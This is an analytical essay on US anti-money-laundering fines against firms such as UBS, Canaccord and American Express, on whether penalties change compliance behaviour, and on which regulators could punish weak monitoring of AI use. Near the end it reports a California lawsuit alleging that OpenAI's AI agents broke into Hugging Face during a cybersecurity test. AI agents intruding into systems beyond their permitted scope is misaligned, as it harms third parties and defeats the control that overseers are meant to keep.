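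Identity checks are probably worthwhile for tools that could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. For ordinary chatbots, they would do more harm than good, exposing millions of people's documents to theft and excluding people without papers to catch misuse that is mostly minor. An employer or hospital that provides a chatbot can already identify its own users.

The bargain depends on applicants being able to appeal, which they can't do effectively without knowing what went wrong. A supplier that can't confirm someone's employer should say so and accept other evidence. Banks can sometimes cite SAR secrecy as the reason they don't explain a decision, but no such rule stops an AI supplier from telling a scientist that a university email address has expired.

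## Penalties and the behaviour they reward

Banks turn away lawful customers partly because regulators mostly fine them for letting suspicious customers through unreported. The fines rarely depend on proof that anyone laundered money. Regulators usually charge a firm with running a deficient anti-money-laundering programme and failing to file suspicious activity reports, and both charges can succeed even if the unreported payments later turn out to be innocent.

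### What the fines punish

Most of a firm's exposure to penalties comes from the state of its anti-money-laundering programme. Under the rates in FinCEN's 2026 order against the broker UBS Financial Services, the agency can fine a firm up to $71,545 for each day it willfully runs an inadequate programme. For each missing suspicious activity report, it can fine the firm the greater of $71,545 or the amount of the transaction, up to $286,184.

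Canaccord Genuity, another broker, broke the rules for 2,313 days and failed to file at least 160 SARs. At those rates, with each day counted as one programme violation, it could have owed about $165 million for those violations and $11 million to $46 million for the missing reports. FinCEN settled for $80 million in total.

FinCEN considers ten factors when it decides on a penalty, and proof of laundering isn't one of them. The factors include the harm done, what managers knew, any earlier violations, whether the firm disclosed the problem and how quickly it fixed it.

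The amounts in the headlines are easy to misread. American Express failed to properly report roughly $13 billion of suspected trade-based laundering, in which criminals disguise money as payment for goods that are mispriced or don't exist. Bureaucracy Times' *American Express Hit With $350 Million Penalty After Regulators Identify $13 Billion* (2026) rightly points out that the orders don't state how much of this was criminal. UBS's $10.5 billion is even weaker evidence of crime, because it covers every foreign-currency wire that the firm failed to monitor properly, suspicious or not.

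Even when a customer's crime is proven, the charge against the bank may concern its AML programme. An EagleBank customer pleaded guilty to bank fraud in 2020. According to Gibson Dunn, the bank's settlement in June 2026 was for willfully failing to establish an effective AML programme.

### What "willful" means

FinCEN can impose civil fines for these violations only if the firm acted willfully. Reckless disregard, as in Bank of America's case, and willful blindness both meet that standard, so the firm need not have committed a deliberate crime.

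A compliance chief who reads a memo reporting that half of the ignored alerts in a sample deserved a SAR, and does nothing, is probably showing reckless disregard, even if the chief sincerely hoped the sample was a fluke. A chief who cancels the sampling to avoid such memos is closer to willful blindness. A firm that has a broken data feed but has never had any sign of it may be showing neither.

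Warnings therefore matter a great deal as evidence, so a firm that tests its monitoring and ignores the results leaves more evidence against itself than a firm that never tests. FinCEN counters this by giving credit for prompt repairs and voluntary disclosure, but a cautious lawyer could still advise against testing. The same advice would tempt a firm that monitors its staff's use of AI, though this is an inference.

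### The 2026 penalties

The table covers the year's other large US penalties. Bank of America's, in October, appear in the section on alert thresholds.

| Firm | Period of conduct | Penalty | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaccord Genuity | March 2018 to June 2024 | $80 million, 6 March | Too few trained staff, and trading reports that nobody read |
| UBS Financial Services | January 2019 to June 2023 | $125 million, 3 August | Foreign-currency wires still not properly monitored after a 2018 order |
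| American Express National Bank | June 2014 to May 2025 | $350 million, 8 October | Attention to deposits rather than the much larger card business |

Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* gives the date of the UBS order. Bureaucracy Times gives the exact period for American Express. The OCC's announcement, reproduced in *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026), refers only to "the past decade".

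The official periods make the delays look shorter than they were, because some of the failures had begun much earlier.

| Firm | First known failure | From first failure to this penalty | From end of conduct to this penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaccord Genuity | 2013 | about 13 years | 20 months |
| UBS Financial Services | 2004 | about 22 years | 37 months |
| American Express National Bank | 2014 | about 12 years | about 16 months |

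These three cases ended in large fines, so their delays were probably longer than usual. A firm that repairs its programme after a critical examination may never appear in a public order. But in all three cases, most of the delay came while the failures were still going on, rather than during the settlement afterwards.

FINRA, the regulator, knew about the problem at Canaccord from the beginning. The firm was one of the five busiest dealers in very cheap shares, which are easy to manipulate because few people trade them. FINRA criticised the firm's monitoring in 2013 and 2016, and both times Canaccord promised in writing to improve.

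Canaccord made some improvements. But according to FinCEN, many of the reports meant to catch suspicious trading went unread for months or years, and staff sometimes set the reports' parameters to flag fewer trades. When FINRA asked for evidence that someone was reviewing the reports, two compliance employees falsified it. Canaccord later dismissed the two employees.

American Express concentrated its risk assessment on a fairly narrow range of deposit accounts, although most of its business is in credit and charge cards. The OCC also criticised its staffing, expertise, training and independent testing. American Express neither admitted nor denied the findings. BNN Bloomberg's *American Express fined US$350M for insufficient anti-money laundering program* (2026) reports that American Express's chief executive, Stephen Squeri, didn't expect the penalty or the cost of fixing the problems to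 change the company's financial guidance for 2026 or 2027.

### UBS, fined twice for the same gap

From 2004, the monitoring software at UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's US brokerage, did not capture who sent or received foreign-currency wires, or which countries the money moved between. In December 2018 FinCEN fined the brokerage $14.5 million for this and other failings. UBS had told FinCEN it expected a new system to be monitoring the wires by mid-2019.

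Within weeks of the settlement, senior executives knew they would miss that date, but they didn't tell FinCEN. UBS had no stopgap for its retail accounts. For its commodities accounts, it relied until March 2021 on a spreadsheet that staff put together by hand from four systems in a dozen steps. In one run, nearly half the records had no valid account number. For about two years the spreadsheet also undercounted customers' totals, so hundreds of transactions raised no alert. The head of UBS's US holding company insisted on more frequent checks, but staff never ran the report more often than quarterly.

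The new system had gaps as well. UBS had connected it to a partial data feed instead of the complete one available at the end of each day. In a one-month sample, more than 5% of foreign-currency wires never reached the system, and roughly another 12% arrived without some details about the other party. A payments team changed the label on some wires from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", and the system stopped monitoring those too.

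UBS produced a monthly report on how well the monitoring model was working, and it never showed a problem. Nobody at UBS was responsible for tracing wires from their source to the monitoring system. In 2022, the firm began to understand the gap after FinCEN and other regulators asked whether the new system covered these wires. A later review led UBS to file dozens of SARs years late.

UBS failed to monitor about 61,500 wires properly over four and a half years, or about 55 each working day. That is few enough that a shortage of reviewers is a poor excuse. One full-time reviewer could have read nearly all of them at ten minutes each, and even at an hour each, seven reviewers would have been enough. Missing names and addresses would have made the reviews slower and less useful, but UBS could have started by collecting them.

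The first fine was also small for the length of the failure. It covered conduct from 2004 to April 2017, so it came to about $1.1 million a year. The second came to about $28 million a year, which is a much stronger incentive. But the whole $125 million is less than one day's revenue for the parent group, which took in about $49.6 billion in 2025.

I doubt a larger fine in 2018 would have been enough by itself. It might have persuaded executives to hire more people, but they wouldn't have learned from it that a label had changed. The 2018 settlement relied on UBS's assurances about the new system, and FinCEN learned of the delay only through a later investigation.

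The 2026 order is better in this respect. An independent consultant must trace data through the monitoring system, and another must test high-risk customers' files twice, the second time to see whether the changes worked. UBS must file every SAR that the first consultant or FinCEN recommends, whereas Community Federal can reject its consultant's recommendations.

FinCEN also gave UBS a financial reason to finish the outside review and the improvements that follow it. Of the $125 million, $48 million is credit for payments to three other regulators and $62 million goes to the Treasury. The remaining $15 million is due by the end of May 2028, but FinCEN can waive any part that UBS spends on the review and improvements. The second round of tests matters more than the amount spent, because spending money on consultants doesn't prove that monitoring works.

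### Fines on individuals

Shareholders pay a bank's fine, and the managers who made the savings may have left by then. Fining managers personally is meant to correct this. In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 over the alert caps described earlier. According to FinCEN, two of his subordinates had told him they thought the caps made the monitoring system inadequate.

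The executive's penalty was about 0.2% of the $185 million that FinCEN assessed against the bank. Spread over the five or more years the caps were in place, it comes to at most $90,000 a year. But it probably hurt more than the loss of money alone, because an executive who has been publicly penalised will struggle to find a similar job.

Personal penalties work best against someone who knew about the problem and had the power to fix it. LaFontaine was a fair target because he had received the memos and held a senior post. But if regulators fine a compliance officer who asked for 20 more staff and got two, they punish the person who raised the problem while the executive who refused the money keeps the bonus. Good candidates may then avoid compliance jobs.

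In 2025 FINRA suspended Canaccord's former chief compliance officer and another former manager, according to Global Relay's *Canaccord Genuity fined record $80m by US regulators*. The Federal Reserve's order against American Express instead bars the company from keeping or rehiring certain employees who took part in the misconduct and left after discipline, and requires it to help with investigations of individuals.

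Such cases remain unusual. *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M in October* (2026) lists the OCC's actions for that month, including bans on a bank teller who had stolen about $292,000 from customers and an operations worker accused of embezzlement. Theft by a teller is much easier to prove than an executive's responsibility for a budget.

### When underfunding pays

Let *S* be what a firm saves each year by underfunding its monitoring, *T* the number of years it does so, *q* the chance that a regulator finds out and fines it, and *F* the fine. Ignoring everything else, underfunding makes financial sense if:

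**S × T > q × F**

Suppose a broker leaves 48 compliance jobs empty and saves $6 million a year for ten years. It faces a 40% chance of a $100 million fine. If caught, it must also spend $50 million on consultants and on reviewing old transactions. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the firm counts | Saving | Average cost of being caught | Gain from underfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine alone | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |
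| The fine and the clean-up | $60 million | $60 million | nothing |
| Both, paid after 12 years, in today's money | $46 million | $33 million | $13 million |

The last row discounts future money at 5% a year. Delay alone makes a break-even choice profitable, and 12 years is the shortest delay in the table of real cases. The choice can look even better to the manager making it, because a manager who stays for four years gets credit for $24 million in savings and will probably be working elsewhere when the fine arrives.

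Raising *F* or *q* can change the firm's choice. Doubling the chance of detection to 80% has the same effect on the average cost as doubling the fine and clean-up bill, but it also finds problems earlier. FinCEN's proposed whistleblower rule, published in April 2026, could help with detection. According to Gibson Dunn, an informant could receive up to 30% of what the government collects if the penalty exceeds $1 million. Compliance and audit staff would qualify after waiting 120 days, which gives their employer time to act first. The rule could cover someone like the U.S. Bank employee who wrote that alert numbers depended on staffing.

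The formula leaves out a lot, including lost customers, restrictions on growth and the harm done by the crimes themselves. TD Bank's guilty plea, for example, had consequences beyond its fine. Firms also don't always make such calculations. UBS's wrong data feed looks like carelessness, and no sensible executive would have chosen it to save money.

### Whether fines change behaviour

There is little research on whether AML fines make banks monitor better. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested a much simpler case in *A Fine Is a Price*. Six Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late, while four others changed nothing. Late arrivals at the six roughly doubled. Parents seem to have treated the small fine as a fee for extra care, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

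A bank's situation differs from a parent's, and bank fines can reach hundreds of millions of dollars rather than a few dollars. But UBS's first penalty came to $1.1 million for each year of failure, which was small enough to look like a fee.

In *Financial Penalties and Bank Performance*, Köster and Pelster (2017) studied 671 penalties imposed on 68 listed banks between 2007 and 2014. Penalties of all kinds reduced pre-tax profits, but the researchers found no link with after-tax profits, which they explained by banks deducting some penalties from their taxable income. Share prices tended to rise when a penalty was announced, perhaps because investors were relieved that the case was over. The study didn't test whether the banks behaved better afterwards, but its results suggest that shareholders often put little pressure on managers to avoid the next fine.

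There is better evidence that AML rules affect where money goes. *Drug Money and Bank Lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2020) found that after Colombia introduced stricter controls in 2008, bank deposits fell in areas with a lot of drug trafficking. The affected banks also lent less elsewhere, which hurt small firms that had nothing to do with drugs. The controls applied to the whole industry, so the study doesn't show what a fine on one bank achieves.

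Community Federal Savings Bank, like UBS, is a repeat case. American Banker notes that the bank's 2026 order over automatically closed alerts was its second from the OCC, after a 2020 order that required a strategic plan to control its AML risk. Repeat cases are discouraging, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, because firms that fixed their programmes after one order attract no attention.

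UBS and Canaccord had both promised improvements for years, and both made important repairs only after FinCEN began investigating. In these two cases, an investigator's request for data seems to have prompted more change than an earlier fine or a written promise. A proper study would compare staffing, coverage and below-threshold results at fined banks and similar unfined ones, before and after the penalty. Regulators hold much of that information, but most of it is confidential.

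A fall in total fines doesn't necessarily mean that banks have improved. PYMNTS's *Money Laundering and Sanction Fines Fall 61% Amid US Deregulation* compares a year's fines with those of 2024, which included TD Bank's $3 billion. Daniel Stipano, a former OCC official, attributed the fall largely to policy but acknowledged that TD's fine had skewed the comparison. Others pointed to job cuts and a 43-day government shutdown.

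### Process, results and FinCEN's proposal

Critics say that punishing firms for poor processes encourages them to produce paperwork. If an examiner asks whether someone reviewed a report, the firm can show a signature whether or not the signer read it. Canaccord's falsified reviews are an extreme example. Legal defensive behaviour, such as banks filing weak SARs to protect themselves, is more common.

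Regulators would struggle to judge banks by results instead, because results are very hard to observe. Nobody knows how much laundering passes through a bank. If a bank reports very little, it may have honest customers or a broken detector, and a regulator who looked only at reports couldn't tell which. Convictions arrive years later and depend on the police. A bank could also take every sensible precaution and still miss a clever launderer.

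Besides counting signatures and convictions, regulators can test whether the controls work. They can pick 1,000 payments from the bank's ledger and count how many reached the monitoring system, or have someone re-read a random sample of closed alerts. UBS found its missing 5% by sampling a single month. A bank can't pass either test with a well-written policy, so the results would be a better basis for penalties than the number of documents in a file.

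FinCEN moved some way towards judging effectiveness in April 2026, when it proposed new rules for AML programmes. According to Gibson Dunn, the proposal would separate a firm's duty to establish a programme from its duty to maintain it. Regulators could act over poor maintenance only if the failure to implement an effective programme was "significant or systemic". They also could not interfere with a firm's reasonable decisions about where to put its resources.

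Bank regulators would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice and a chance to comment before taking significant supervisory action over an AML programme. PYMNTS had earlier reported that the administration wanted to let FinCEN veto such findings, which would be a stronger power than the right to comment that Gibson Dunn describes.

The proposal was still not final in late October 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

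All the large cases in this section would probably meet the new test, because failures that last a decade or involve billions of dollars are systemic by most definitions. The proposal would make more difference to a small, early failure, such as a new app that a bank hasn't yet connected to its monitoring. If regulators wait until such a failure is systemic, banks will waste less time on trivial findings, but some gaps will last longer. In the invented example, if the chance of being caught fell from 40% to 20%, the fine and clean-up bill would have to double to $300 million to keep underfunding from being profitable.

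Much will depend on what regulators consider a "reasonable" use of resources. A bank has a good defence if it moves staff from routine cash alerts to suspected trafficking and still checks a sample of the alerts it sets aside. A bank that cuts its reviewers and stops sampling shouldn't be able to use that defence.

### Who can punish weak AI monitoring

AI use monitoring has no equivalent of the daily fine for an inadequate AML programme. Regulators must use laws written for other purposes, and what they can punish depends on the type of firm.

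| Authority | Firms it can reach | What it can use now |
|---|---|---|
| US bank regulators | Banks | Powers over unsafe or unsound practices, and AML law where AI is part of the AML programme |
| SEC and FINRA | Brokers and investment advisers | Rules on supervision, compliance and record-keeping |
| US health department | Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Duties to record and review activity in systems that hold patient data |
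| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Most companies, but not banks | The ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
| US state attorneys general | Varies by state | Consumer protection and other state law |
| EU authorities | Firms that process personal data or fall under the AI Act | Data protection law now, and more of the AI Act from December 2027 |

No regulator appears to have fined a bank, broker or hospital specifically for failing to monitor its staff's or customers' use of AI, so precedents have to come from other kinds of cases.

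In the closest health care case, Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle with the US health department over a breach that did not involve AI. For a year, someone had used the login of a former employee at an affiliated doctor's office to view the records of about 80,000 people. The group had not regularly reviewed its records of who was using the system, although it had identified this risk in its own assessments. The department could make a very similar case against a hospital that lets an AI agent search patient records without anyone reading the agent's log. This is an inference from the rule, because the department has not yet brought such a case.

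The fines for off-channel messages are a warning to brokers, because the SEC could punish missing AI prompts in the same way if they count as business records. The SEC's best-known early AI cases, however, concerned false claims about using AI, for which two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 in March 2024.

Two other cases concern firms' control of their own AI systems. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. It alleged that Rite Aid had used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters without reasonable safeguards and failed to test or monitor how often it accused the wrong people. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims that it had, among other things, failed to test its AI lending models for unfair results. Both cases suggest that a firm must check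 its AI, but the harm came from the systems' errors, whereas monitoring of AI use looks mainly for misuse.

The FTC has since turned to AI suppliers. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible consumer protection violations. Later in October, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. These demands don't establish that either Anthropic or OpenAI broke the law.

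The FTC's powers also suit this problem less well than FinCEN's. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something important. The FTC could more easily act against a supplier that promised to monitor for fraud and didn't than against one that promised nothing, which gives suppliers a reason to promise little. The FTC usually can't collect a civil fine for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company breaks it, so a supplier's first failure could cost even less than UBS's did.

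California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). The court has not yet ruled on that claim. The case concerns a supplier's control over its own agents, but a ruling on what counts as adequate could later influence what courts expect of a broker or hospital that runs agents itself.

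In the EU, data protection authorities can already fine a firm up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to secure personal data. That could cover a bank that let staff paste client files into public chatbots without sensible precautions. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, firms that use high-risk systems will have to monitor how those systems operate or face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The European Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models on the same scale since August 2026. The financial supervisor will usually enforce the rules for high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services, and it already has staff who know how to examine a monitoring system.

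FinCEN can fine a firm for a weak AML programme before anyone proves a crime, while most cases about AI begin after visible harm. Suppose a hospital saves $1 million a year for five years by not reviewing its AI logs, and there is a 5% chance that this leads to a public incident and a penalty. The penalty would have to be $100 million for its expected cost to equal the $5 million saved. Few hospitals could pay that, so a regulator would do better to inspect a sample of hospitals every year and impose a modest fine on each one that hadn't reviewed its logs.
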